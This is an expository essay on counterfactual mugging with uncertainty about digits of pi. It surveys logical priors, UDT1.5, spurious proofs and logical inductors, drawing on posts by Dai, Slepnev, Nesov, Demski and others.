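Suppose the agent has time to compute the digit after it hears the offer. Omega never lies, so the calculation can only confirm what the agent already knows. A commenter on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), which poses a closely related problem, called such a calculation "a ritual of cognition without purpose". But the calculation does make a difference to an agent that uses UDT as Dai first described it, because that agent ignores Omega's announcement but not its own proofs. Once it has proved that the digit is even, it expects no reward for being a payer.

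An agent might also have computed the digit long before Omega appeared, so that it never considers the offer without knowing the digit. But at some earlier time the agent, or the programmer who built it, didn't know the digit and would have valued the policy of paying at $4,950.

An agent was never uncertain whether 1 = 1, so even an updateless agent has no reason to pay in that case, unless it cares about how Omega picks its statements.

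A person with a pencil can't feasibly compute the millionth digit of pi, but it might be as obvious as 1 = 1 to an agent with a fast enough computer. It seems that an agent that keeps getting more powerful should stop paying at some point, even though Omega's offer stays the same.

### A program written in ignorance

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Vladimir Slepnev argued that an agent can't stop paying just because it has become able to compute the digit. He set out the same argument step by step in the comments on Dai's post:

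1. A good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing.
2. Precommitting is like writing a successor program that will make the decision later.
3. Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program, P, that will face Omega with as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
4. The AI has only one thing to settle, which is whether P pays when Omega asks.
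5. Making P a payer is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half values this bet at $4,950, so it makes P a payer.

By the first premise, P is then right to pay, even after proving that the digit is even. To be consistent, an AI must keep using its original odds for the digit, however much it later works out. Slepnev called these odds a "logical prior". He compared them to an updateless agent's prior over physical worlds, which he read as a record of how much the agent's creator cares about each world.

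Slepnev found this conclusion startling. From P's point of view, Omega might as well be asking for money because 2 + 2 = 4. If P used a logical prior, it would accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after calculating that no such worlds exist.

He put the conflict more sharply in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit, should pay. A "smart" agent, which finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But if the stupid agent has to write a smart one, it will write one that pays. Each claim looks plausible on its own, but the third contradicts the second if it is a guide to what the smart agent should do.

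This can happen without a programmer. Demski pointed out in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) that a limited updateless agent that improves its beliefs by proving theorems will become an able one. Unless something stops it, it will eventually refuse offers that its earlier self wanted it to accept. Limited agents therefore don't want to become able ones, which is awkward for any theory in which an agent's mathematical beliefs simply improve with time.

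Demski was inclined to accept that agents should be updateless about mathematics too, because this maximises expected value as judged before the answer is known. Someone who rejected that standard for the coin is unlikely to accept it here. He also recalled an argument from Garrabrant that resembles Dai's about edited copies. When you seem to have proved that the digit is even, you may be in a simulation where Omega has tampered with your reasoning, so you should follow the policy you would have endorsed in advance, which is to pay. Demski asked how much this depends on Omega's method. It seems to depend on it a great deal, because an Omega that makes its prediction while the digit is still unknown has no need to deceive a simulation, and an agent that knows this can trust its own proof.

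### Which premise to give up

A refuser can accept steps two through six of Slepnev's argument. Those steps imply that the limited AI is wise to write a payer, but not that the payer acts wisely in paying. Similarly, someone who takes a pill before a coin toss to become a payer may still be making a mistake when they pay. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* made a similar distinction. The commenter thought that logical priors were very likely the right answer to what kind of AI to write, but that Dai's question of which decision theory he himself should follow was much harder.

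Another commenter asked whether anyone had proved that agents that always do what they would have precommitted to doing come out ahead. The answer was no, because a universe could punish agents for precommitting, and no strategy does best in every possible universe. The commenter then asked for a proof that excluded universes that specifically punish precommitment. Nobody in the thread had one, though one reply said the claim seemed obviously true and was only hard to formalise.

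The sixth step depends on the AI betting on mathematics the same way it bets on coins. Slepnev conceded that his argument might only show that representing logical uncertainty by probabilities is odd. But an AI that refused all bets on mathematics would lose a lot. It would have to turn down an offer of $10,000 against $100 on an unknown digit, even with no prediction or mugging involved.

Nesov objected to the fourth step. He said the AI doesn't have to choose between a program that pays and one that refuses, because it can write a program that computes the digit and acts on the result. A commenter called Tyrrell answered that this gives P no further options. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so by the time P has to act, it can already infer from the request what the calculation would show. Nesov agreed that there was only one choice to make, and said it should be to refuse.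 Slepnev briefly thought Nesov's objection had defeated his argument, then added a note saying it hadn't.

### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev was simplifying a problem from Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In it, you wake up as a paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it has given you control of a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given a different universe to a staple maximiser.

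| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | What it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (as Omega found) | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

You check the digit yourself and get the same answer. A staple maximiser then asks you to hand over the universe. It says that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to a deal in which whichever of you got control gave it to the other. With or without the deal, you would have had a one-half chance of getting paperclips, but the deal would have raised the number from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

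Dai asked how far this reasoning should go. If the staple maximiser is right, you might also owe it whatever you would have agreed to before you knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if it is wrong, it isn't clear whether you should have accepted the deal even before you knew the digit.

In Dai's story, as in the mugging, you give something up in the real world because of a gain you would have made in an impossible one. But Omega doesn't predict anyone here. It sets up the universe and leaves, so Dai could state the problem without saying how Omega works out what someone would do if a false statement were true. You still have to judge whether the staple maximiser would have given up control if the digit had been even. Dai's answer was that this judgment is part of solving the problem and isn't needed to state it.

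Including the staple maximiser also means that someone actually benefits from the sacrifice. While neither player knows the digit, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and both do better if both are willing to swap. Once they know it, the winner can only lose by swapping, because the loser no longer has anything to offer in return.

Dai's practical example is two people who are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They don't know how powerful it will become or how efficiently it could serve each of them, and some of this uncertainty is logical. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, but these weights will probably look wrong once they learn the facts. Or they could have the AI set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule. By the staple maximiser's reasoning, they should bargain while pretending to know even less than they do. Dai didn't say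 which was right. One commenter thought the same problem arises for a single person with conflicting values, who perhaps shouldn't merge them into a fixed compromise until they know more of the relevant facts.

### Finding out which worlds there are

Nesov first answered that the paperclip maximiser should keep the universe. In his view, an agent that pays after a coin toss is coordinating with the self it would have been if the coin had landed the other way. To do so, it only has to set aside the knowledge the two don't share. This differs from going back to an earlier time, because the two can still use anything they both know now. Both maximisers can compute the millionth digit, so a plan they make with that knowledge will favour the world where the digit is odd, and the staple maximiser has nothing to trade there.

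This answer depends on the difference between learning which possible world you are in and learning which worlds are possible. Before a coin toss, the agent's list of possible worlds includes both heads worlds and tails worlds. When Omega announces tails, the agent learns that it is in a tails world, but the heads worlds stay on the list, so the policy of paying is still worth $4,950 on average across the list. When the agent computes the digit, it learns that the digit is even in every world, so the worlds with an odd digit come off the list. Paying is then worth −$100, even to an agent that chooses policies for the whole list.

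A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses boxes and calculators to explain the difference. A box may be full in some possible worlds and empty in others, so opening one tells you which kind of world you are in. A calculator that isn't broken shows the same result in all of them. The comment says that UDT normally treats everything it observes as if it came from a box and does its mathematics separately, and that it has no rule for an observation that changes the value of the plan it belongs to. Omega's request is such an observation, since Omega asks only if the digit is even. The agent could foresee, before anything happened, that the plan would look worse from one of its own branches. The commenter didn't know how to weigh these points of view against each other, but thought refusing seemed to be the answer here.

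One suggestion is that the agent remove the impossible worlds from its list and give the new list to a fresh copy of its decision procedure. This is easy to describe, but it turns the agent into the one that can compute the digit and refuses to pay, and a limited agent would still want to prevent that change.

The distinction is also not firm. In a deterministic universe, an agent that knew the starting conditions and the laws of physics could compute how Omega's coin would land. Tails would then be true in every world on its list, and by Nesov's reasoning it should refuse in the original mugging too. According to the comment about boxes and calculators, there is no clear dividing line, and the distinction depends on which worlds the agent started with. If so, the distinction can't by itself explain why a person should treat the two muggings differently, since a person who hasn't computed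 the digit has both parities on the list.

Dai asked Nesov to consider an earlier choice. Suppose Omega explains the set-up before you can compute the digit, and offers to replace you with an agent that will later give up control. By the odds you have then, accepting turns a one-half chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips into a one-half chance of 10²⁰. Dai asked which decision theory would refuse, and how it could justify refusing.

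Nesov said that this had convinced him he was confused. It troubled him that learning the digit seemed to make things worse whichever way it came out. A winner who knows it has won can get only 10¹⁰, a loser who knows it has lost gets nothing, and the 10²⁰ that both could have hoped for is gone. He then decided that nothing was wrong with this, because only a loser can receive the 10²⁰, and only from a winner that doesn't know it has won, so the prize naturally disappears when the winner finds out. Later he added that he had changed his mind back.

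Slepnev had another reason to pay. About half of such digits are even and half are odd, so an agent that meets many Omegas with different digits does better if it always pays. Over 1,000 offers, it would expect about 500 rewards and 500 requests for payment, for a net gain of $4.95 million in real money. Slepnev admitted that bringing in other Omegas was cheating. Nesov agreed, because the agent would then be coordinating with people in other muggings, while the agent that keeps its money does best for any single digit. He thought the problem description should mention the other muggings if they matter.

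### A straight bet on the digit

An agent with a logical prior would be making a mistake if it avoided mathematics in case it learned something that would stop it from paying, because calculation can help it with ordinary bets. Suppose someone offers to pay the agent $100 if the digit is even and take $100 if it is odd, and the agent may compute the digit before it answers. Accepting without computing the digit is worth nothing on average. Computing it and accepting only if it is even is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 by the prior, minus the cost of the calculation. If the agent could also choose which side to bet on, computing the digit would make it sure of winning $100.

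Slepnev wanted a theory that would have an agent pay in the mugging but still compute the digit for a straight bet. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* he pointed out that keeping the prior fixed isn't enough. An agent that always gives each parity a probability of one half, and chooses between "accept" and "decline" on those odds, will treat the bet as a coin toss even if it could easily compute the digit.

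He borrowed the remedy from Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, which describes an agent that chooses what program to turn itself into and how long to think before it does so. In the straight bet, such an agent compares "accept" with "compute the digit, then accept if it is even". The second program does better under the prior because it gives the right answer whether the digit is even or odd. In the mugging, the agent compares "pay" with "compute the digit, then refuse if it is even". Here the program that computes the digit is worth nothing, and the one that simply pays is worth $4,950.

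The same prior leads to different behaviour because, in the mugging, the agent's winnings on an odd digit depend on what it would do if the digit were even. In the straight bet, its winnings on an even digit depend only on what it does when the digit is even. The agent is free to compute the digit in both cases, as long as it has chosen a program that won't use the result to avoid paying.

### A hint that Omega leaves alone

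Alex Appel found that even in a mugging, an agent can sometimes do better by learning something first. In Appel's example, one bit decides the game and another is a hint. The hint is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the deciding bit matches it 75 per cent of the time. If the deciding bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If the deciding bit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid had the bit been 0. The agent may look at the hint before it chooses a policy.

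Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Suppose instead that the agent pays only when the hint is 1. On that hint, the reward comes with probability 0.75 and the request with probability 0.25, so paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. On a hint of 0, paying would be worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent is better off refusing and getting nothing. Since the two hints are equally likely, this policy is worth 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625.

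This works only if Omega holds the hint fixed. When the deciding bit is 1, Omega must predict what the agent would have done on 0 given the hint the agent actually received. Suppose Omega instead predicts before the hint exists. Omega knows that if the deciding bit is 0, the hint will be 1 only a quarter of the time, so it expects the selective agent to pay with probability 0.25. If Omega gives the reward with that probability, the agent's expected gain from rewards is 0.5 × 0.25 × $2 = $0.25, and its expected loss from requests is 0.5 × 0.25 × $1 = $0.125.

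| Policy | Omega holds the hint fixed | Omega predicts before the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only when the hint is 1 | $0.625 | $0.125 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Appel generalized from this that an agent should first learn everything that would be the same in Omega's imagined alternative, and only then choose a policy for what is left. If a piece of information stays fixed, the agent can pick the best policy separately for each form it might take. It could still pick the same policy every time, so it can't do worse on average than if it had never looked. This is the usual proof that free information never hurts, with policies in place of acts. Appel cautioned that the proof assumes ordinary probabilities and doesn't strictly cover an agent that is uncertain about mathematics.

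The principle somewhat weakens the successor-program argument. Slepnev's limited AI has good reason to write a program that pays, but the program doesn't have to ignore everything the AI didn't know. If a quick test gave a hint about the digit's parity, and Omega would hold the test's result fixed, the AI would want its successor to run the test and act on it. A complete calculation of the digit is a hint that is always right. If Omega somehow held even that fixed, the best plan would be to pay only when the digit is odd, which collects the rewards at no cost. Appel concluded that being updateless about mathematics has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

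### The symmetric case with a digit

In 2020 Leong extended his counterfactual prisoner's dilemma to mathematical facts. Omega tells you the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi and asks for $100 whether it is odd or even. It also pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it told you the opposite parity. As with the coin, someone who always pays ends up with $9,900, and someone who never pays gets nothing.

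Leong at first assumed that no such version was possible, since the digit couldn't have had the other parity. He then reasoned that in a deterministic universe the coin couldn't have landed the other way either. We fail to see the contradiction in the coin's case because we lack information, and in the digit's case because we lack computing power. He granted that we can describe two consistent worlds for the coin but only one for the digit. To avoid this problem, he had Omega predict how you respond to a message about the digit, as Dai had suggested for the mugging.

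Leong borrowed a term from *Two types of updatelessness*, where Demski separates two kinds of problem. In "all-upside" problems, following the policy you would have chosen in advance is better for you in the situation you are in. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to possible selves that you no longer believe in. Demski thought that we probably want agents to handle all-upside problems, but that mixed-upside updatelessness doesn't work when the uncertainty is about mathematics. A commenter objected that any agent who could commit today to paying in a mugging tomorrow would do so, so reflective consistency requires both kinds of updatelessness. Demski replied that if reflective consistency and logical uncertainty prove incompatible, we may have to give up reflective consistency.

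In Leong's digit version, paying has no downside only if you can't check the digit. If you can, you do best by paying only when the message is false, a trick that also works in the mugging. You keep the $100 and still collect the full $10,000, which is $100 more than you would get by always paying, whatever the digit is.

Demski suggested avoiding such trouble with a game in which nobody knows the mathematical fact when it matters, as in his pseudorandom card game, but he wasn't sure this would work for the symmetric case. It seems to work if Omega makes its prediction early. Before anyone can learn anything about the digit, Omega estimates how likely you are to pay if it is even and how likely you are to pay if it is odd. Once everyone can compute the digit, Omega asks for $100 and bases your reward on its estimate for the other parity. Omega never sends a false message, so checking the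 digit doesn't help you. Someone who always pays still ends up with $9,900 after computing the digit.

Leong thought that if you should pay in the symmetric case, you should also pay in the one-sided mugging with a digit. Demski replied, as refusers do in the coin version, that someone can pay in the symmetric case purely to benefit the branch they are in, which gives them no reason to pay in the mugging.

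## Giving probabilities to theories that may be inconsistent

An agent that keeps paying Omega after computing the digit needs probabilities that the calculation doesn't change. Slepnev called these probabilities a logical prior, but he didn't know what kind of mathematical object a logical prior would be. In September 2013 he took the question to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and the researcher Paul Christiano developed most of the ideas behind three constructions. Slepnev described the constructions in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*.

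His first guess was that a logical prior is a probability distribution over theories that the agent's creators hadn't yet found to be inconsistent. A theory here is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Adding the axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even" to PA gives one theory, and adding "the billionth digit of pi is odd" gives another. One of the two is inconsistent, but finding out which requires computing the digit, so the prior should give weight to both.

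The prior also needs some structure. It can't assign one half to every statement, as Demski points out in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. An agent with such a prior would think "paying costs $100 if the digit is even" no more likely than its negation, so it couldn't work out what any policy was worth.

Academic philosophers have also tried to account for ignorance of logic. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) builds on Hacking's work to let a rational person be unsure of logical facts, and describes how that person should revise their probabilities when they learn one. Slepnev's agent must also keep following the same policy after it learns the digit.

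### Adding axioms at random

Fallenstein and Christiano already had a procedure for assigning probabilities to consistent theories. It starts with no axioms and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or disproves an axiom, the procedure skips it. Otherwise, it randomly adds either the axiom or its negation. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets some probability. But once the theory contains enough arithmetic to settle the digit, the procedure can no longer add the false statement about the digit's parity.

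At the workshop, participants tried weakening the test. They called a theory locally consistent if it has no *short* proof of a contradiction. A false statement about a distant digit can pass this test, because disproving it takes a long calculation.

The procedure can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines, and the theory so far is T. Adding an axiom A to T leads to a contradiction in 900 lines, and so does adding the negation of A. Since either A or its negation must hold, the two proofs together show that T is contradictory. But the combined proof is over 1,800 lines long, so T still passes the test if no other proof of a contradiction fits within 1,000 lines. The procedure then accepts T but can't add either A or its negation. With no limit on length this couldn't happen, because T would have failed earlier.

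The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities. They couldn't see how to guarantee that the probability of a statement would then settle instead of swinging back and forth, and they dropped the idea.

### Scoring theories by their consistency

The second construction gives a score to every complete theory, meaning one that contains, for each statement, either that statement or its negation. The score, called the theory's quality, is the probability that the theory satisfies a constraint drawn at random from a long list of local consistency constraints. One constraint might be that a theory containing "A" and "if A then B" must not contain "not B". Consistent theories satisfy every constraint and have quality 1. A theory with the wrong digit of pi must break at least one constraint, but it may satisfy nearly all the others, so its quality can be just below 1. A single statement's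 quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it.

Omega also has to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. Slepnev tried saying that A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. The idea is that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B.

This definition fails when theories tie in quality. If PA proves nothing false, it can't prove its own inconsistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency either. One can therefore add either "PA is consistent" or "PA is inconsistent" to PA without creating a contradiction, and both of the resulting theories have quality 1. By Slepnev's definition, PA counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it is inconsistent. The same problem could arise in the mugging. If the best theory in which the digit is even and the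 agent pays has the same quality as the best one in which the digit is even and the agent refuses, Omega gets both answers and can't tell whether to hand over the $10,000.

### Spurious proofs

The third construction grew out of a known problem with agents that choose by searching for proofs. Such an agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of its surroundings. For each act, it searches for a proof of a statement like "if I do this, I get $10", then takes the act with the highest proven payoff.

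Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. If it takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" counts as true, because its first half is false. A natural proof about the $10 follows the code from the act to the payoff. A spurious proof uses a simulation of the agent to show that it doesn't take the $10, then derives an absurd payoff from the false assumption that it does. An agent that finds the spurious proof first will take the $5, which makes the proof valid.

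Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how an agent's own reasoning can lead it to take $5 instead of $10. The argument uses Löb's theorem: if PA proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA proves the statement. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then there is a spurious proof that the $10 is worth nothing, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take it. The argument works only if the agent knows enough about its search order to be sure that it would find the spurious proof before the natural one.

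Nesov suggested a fix called playing chicken with the universe. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act at once. As long as PA proves nothing false, the agent never finds such a proof and so can't use one to build a spurious proof. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, only a strategy of this kind guarantees the best payoff. He still found it unappealing because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and the strategy is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

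### Sampling proofs by length

Slepnev and Christiano hoped to suppress spurious proofs by giving them little weight. A natural proof doesn't have to simulate the whole agent, so it should usually be shorter than a spurious one. Their method generates random proofs in PA, with longer proofs less likely, and throws out the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "X implies Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. The probability of a payoff given an act is the share of arrows from that act to any payoff that lead to this one.

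Suppose each extra line halves the chance of generating a proof. The agent has a natural proof of 20 lines that taking the $10 earns $10, and a spurious proof of 30 lines that it earns nothing. If there are no other proofs about taking the $10, the natural one is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to be generated. The agent is then about 99.9 per cent confident of getting the $10, and takes it.

For any act, the probabilities of the payoffs add up to 1. If the theory is consistent, the act the agent actually takes leads to a single payoff with probability 1. Slepnev also noticed a similarity to how people think about unsolved problems. When the obvious proofs of a statement fail, people become less confident that it is true.

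However, Slepnev himself, posting as cousin_it, had already shown that a spurious proof can be shorter than the natural one. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), an agent acts on any valid proof that a badly designed proof searcher gives it, and ends up with 5 units of utility instead of 10. He then adds a long calculation to the part of the world program that returns the 10. The natural proof now has to include this calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out and so be much shorter. This agent receives its proofs from elsewhere, so the example doesn't refute the sampling method, but it undermines the assumption that natural proofs are shorter than spurious ones.

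The construction becomes a logical prior when the agent samples from several theories, each with its own weight. The theories don't have to be consistent. A theory with an axiom that gives a false digit still proves everything, as Bloom and Demski warned, but a proof that exploits the contradiction has to compute the digit, so it is long and rarely turns up. Short proofs treat the false axiom as true. This offers an answer to their question of where an agent should stop drawing consequences. The agent gives less and less weight to consequences with longer proofs, without ever stopping outright.

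### Choosing the next program

Sampling proofs alone doesn't stop an agent from treating a straight bet on the digit as a coin toss, so Slepnev had the agent choose a program instead of an action, an idea borrowed from Dai's UDT2.

Dai first proposed UDT2 in January 2011, on a private mailing list, to deal with a different problem. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. One can compute for 10¹⁰⁰ steps before deciding, and the other can compute for vastly more. The second agent is likely to simulate the first and then defect. Dai thought that the first agent should turn itself into a program that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into this same program within a time limit. The second agent then does best to do the same, even if it has simulated everything.

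In Dai's sketch, an agent periodically interrupts its mathematical reasoning and considers what would happen if it became each possible program at that moment. It then becomes the best one, which may be a program that keeps thinking. When Dai reposted the idea in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he said he wasn't very happy with it.

Slepnev's algorithm, UDT1.5, keeps the choice of program but leaves out the choice of when to stop thinking. It starts with a world program U, which returns a utility, and a weighted list of theories. The agent, A, then proceeds as follows:

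1. It considers a program B that it could run.
2. It picks a theory at random, according to the weights, and draws a random valid proof in that theory.
3. It keeps the proof only if the conclusion has the form "if A runs B, then U returns u".
4. It repeats the draw many times, and uses the share of kept proofs that end in each u as the probability of that utility.
5. It calculates the expected utility of B from these probabilities.
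6. It does the same for other programs, runs the best one it has found and returns that program's output.

If the agent has made an observation, it passes this on to B, so choosing a program also means choosing a policy.

The notes don't work through an example, but two theories with equal weight are enough to show the idea. In one the digit is even, and in the other it is odd. The mugging and the straight bet have the same terms as before. If the relevant proofs are about equally long in both theories and computing the digit costs nothing, the programs are worth the following:

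| Program | Digit-even theory | Digit-odd theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging: pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mugging: compute the digit, refuse if even | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet: accept | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Bet: decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet: compute the digit, accept if even | +$100 | $0 | $50 |

The agent doesn't need to compute the digit to fill in the last row. In the digit-odd theory, a short proof can use the parity given by the axiom to show that the program will decline. The calculation that finds the real digit runs only after the agent has chosen this program. In the mugging, the agent chooses "pay", which hands over the $100 whatever a later calculation shows.

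### What remains arbitrary

Slepnev claimed that UDT1.5 solves both problems "given a suitable prior". He called the third attempt successful, but the notes contain no theorem about how the algorithm behaves. He chose the name UDT1.5 because he didn't want to use a whole version number on something that might be wrong.

Defining a suitable prior requires choosing which theories to include, how much weight to give each, and how quickly a proof's probability falls as the proof gets longer. It also requires choosing a proof system, because the length of a proof depends on the system used.

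These choices can change what the agent does. UDT1.5 pools the proofs from all the theories before calculating probabilities, so a theory in which the relevant proof is longer contributes less than its official weight. In the mugging, the digit-odd proof has to cover Omega's prediction, so it might well be longer than the digit-even proof. Suppose each extra line again halves a proof's probability. If the digit-odd proof is seven lines longer, its share falls to 1/129, below the break-even point of 1/101. Paying is then worth about −$22, so the agent refuses. Calculating a program's value in each theory separately and then averaging with fixed weights would avoid this, but the notes define the probabilities differently.

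Nobody seems to have proved that UDT1.5 works in general or directly refuted it. But a counterexample to a related conjecture casts doubt on its reliance on short proofs. At a later workshop, Garrabrant conjectured that if there is a short proof of "if A then B", and any proof of "if A then not B" is much longer, then B is what would really happen if A were true. Sam Eisenstat answered with *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

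In his example, act 2 earns an agent $5. Act 1 earns $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if it finds a proof in PA that act 1 would earn $10. Since PA presumably is consistent, it seems clear that act 1 would earn $10. But there is a proof in PA that it would earn nothing:

1. Suppose the agent takes act 1 and earns something. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise act 1 earns nothing.
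2. The agent takes act 1 only if its search succeeds, so there is a proof in PA that act 1 would earn $10.
3. There is also a proof in PA that the search succeeds and the agent takes act 1. Together, these show in PA that the agent earns $10, and therefore that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent, which contradicts the first step.

If the agent's search has a length limit, PA proves both that act 1 would earn $10 and that it would earn nothing. The proof of the wrong answer is short, and any proof of the right one is longer than the limit, so weighting proofs by length would make someone who reasons in PA nearly certain of the wrong answer. Eisenstat traced the error to step 2, the inference from the act back to the search that must have caused it.

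*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the conjecture by adding "PA is consistent" to the axioms. A very short proof then gives the $10, while the proof of the wrong answer still has to go through Gödel's theorem. The revised version also allows fairly confident claims about a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but not about one whose axioms quickly lead to a contradiction. According to a note later added to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

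*Counterfactual Induction* describes a different obstacle to giving every statement a value based on proof lengths. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and proof lengths give a value of one half to every claim that it will be one of a particular three. There are four such claims. Under any probability distribution, their probabilities add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the claims, but their values add up to only 2. So values based on proof lengths can't always be probabilities. UDT1.5 partly avoids this because it compares only the possible payoffs of one program at a time, and the payoffs' shares add up to 1 by definition.

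### Demski's replacements

Demski looked for a prior that didn't depend on proof length. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), he suggested treating the results of consistency checks as if they were random observations. His example gives any set of statements a probability of 0.25 of failing the check at the first step, 0.125 at the second and so on, for a total of 0.5. The agent picks a policy that specifies an action for each possible series of results. The agent can then learn that a theory is inconsistent without changing the prior it used to choose its policy. Demski argued for this informally and admitted that the random model of consistency would be very rough.

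In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* he wrote that he couldn't see that the UDT1.5 prior had the properties he wanted. An agent that is updateless about mathematics should behave like an ordinary one whenever impossible worlds don't affect its payoff. As a step towards this, he wanted a prior that responds properly to news of a proof. If the agent learns that PA proves that exactly one of several statements is true, its probabilities for those statements should add up to 1. These probabilities should be the same whether the proof comes from the agent's own theorem prover or from another computer running the same logic.

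Demski proved that a computable prior with this property exists. The construction, like the workshop's first one, draws statements at random and adds each one that is consistent with those already accepted. But it tests consistency in a much weaker logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and claims about what is provable. This logic ignores the details of arithmetic, including how to compute digits of pi, so a false claim about a digit can pass. The procedure also never gets stuck by rejecting both a statement and its negation. Because the logic puts no limit on the length of proofs, both could fail only if the statements accepted earlier were already inconsistent, and the test prevents that.

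Demski combined this prior with UDT1.5's method of choosing a program. Someone who was apparently one of UDT1.5's authors welcomed the attempt in a reply and said they weren't too attached to the old prior. But Demski hadn't shown that the new prior's probabilities would become coherent as the agent proved more theorems, or found a way for the agent to lose confidence in a statement after a long, fruitless search for a proof.

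## Logical inductors and the moment of choosing a policy

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced logical inductors, algorithms whose probabilities for mathematical statements become coherent as more theorems are proved. An agent that acts on an inductor's latest probabilities will refuse to pay Omega once it has computed the digit. Later proposals therefore have the agent choose its policy at an earlier stage, when the digit still seemed about as likely to be odd as even, but it is hard to say which stage that should be.

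### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats each statement as a stock. A share in "the millionth digit of pi is even" is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and has to buy and sell at that price. The price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so 50 cents means 50 per cent.

A theorem prover derives more theorems each day from a set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic. The aim is for statements to have sensible prices long before the prover proves or disproves them.

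A trader is a program that takes each day's prices and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can make money without determining whether any given statement is true. If shares of "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" cost 40 cents each, it can buy one of each for 80 cents and is guaranteed to get back $1.

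A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at stake, and from then on it gains 50 cents on every share it buys. Formally, we value the trader's holdings each day in every way that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

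A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for any theorem prover. Their algorithm considers more traders each day, combines them into a single trader, and finds prices at which this trader has nothing to gain by buying or selling.

Such prices exist only because a trader's orders have to change smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at any other price would trade at every price. If it has to switch gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between. The inductor's prices for such statements tend towards 50 cents.

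### The price of an uncomputed digit

Logical inductors handle Savage's example of a person betting on a remote digit of pi fairly well. Suppose each statement in a list says that some digit of pi is a 7, and the positions grow so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a part of the list where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of the nth statement on day n tends to 10 cents. If the statements instead say that the digits are even, and even digits are unpredictable in the same way at a rate of one half, the price tends to 50 cents.

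To see why, suppose the price of "even" keeps dropping to 40 cents or less. A trader that buys whenever this happens pays at most 40 cents for shares that pay out $1 about half the time, so it gains at least 10 cents a share on average. In the proof, the trader never holds more than one share in total on statements that are still undecided, which limits what it can lose while it waits for the prover to settle them. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow.

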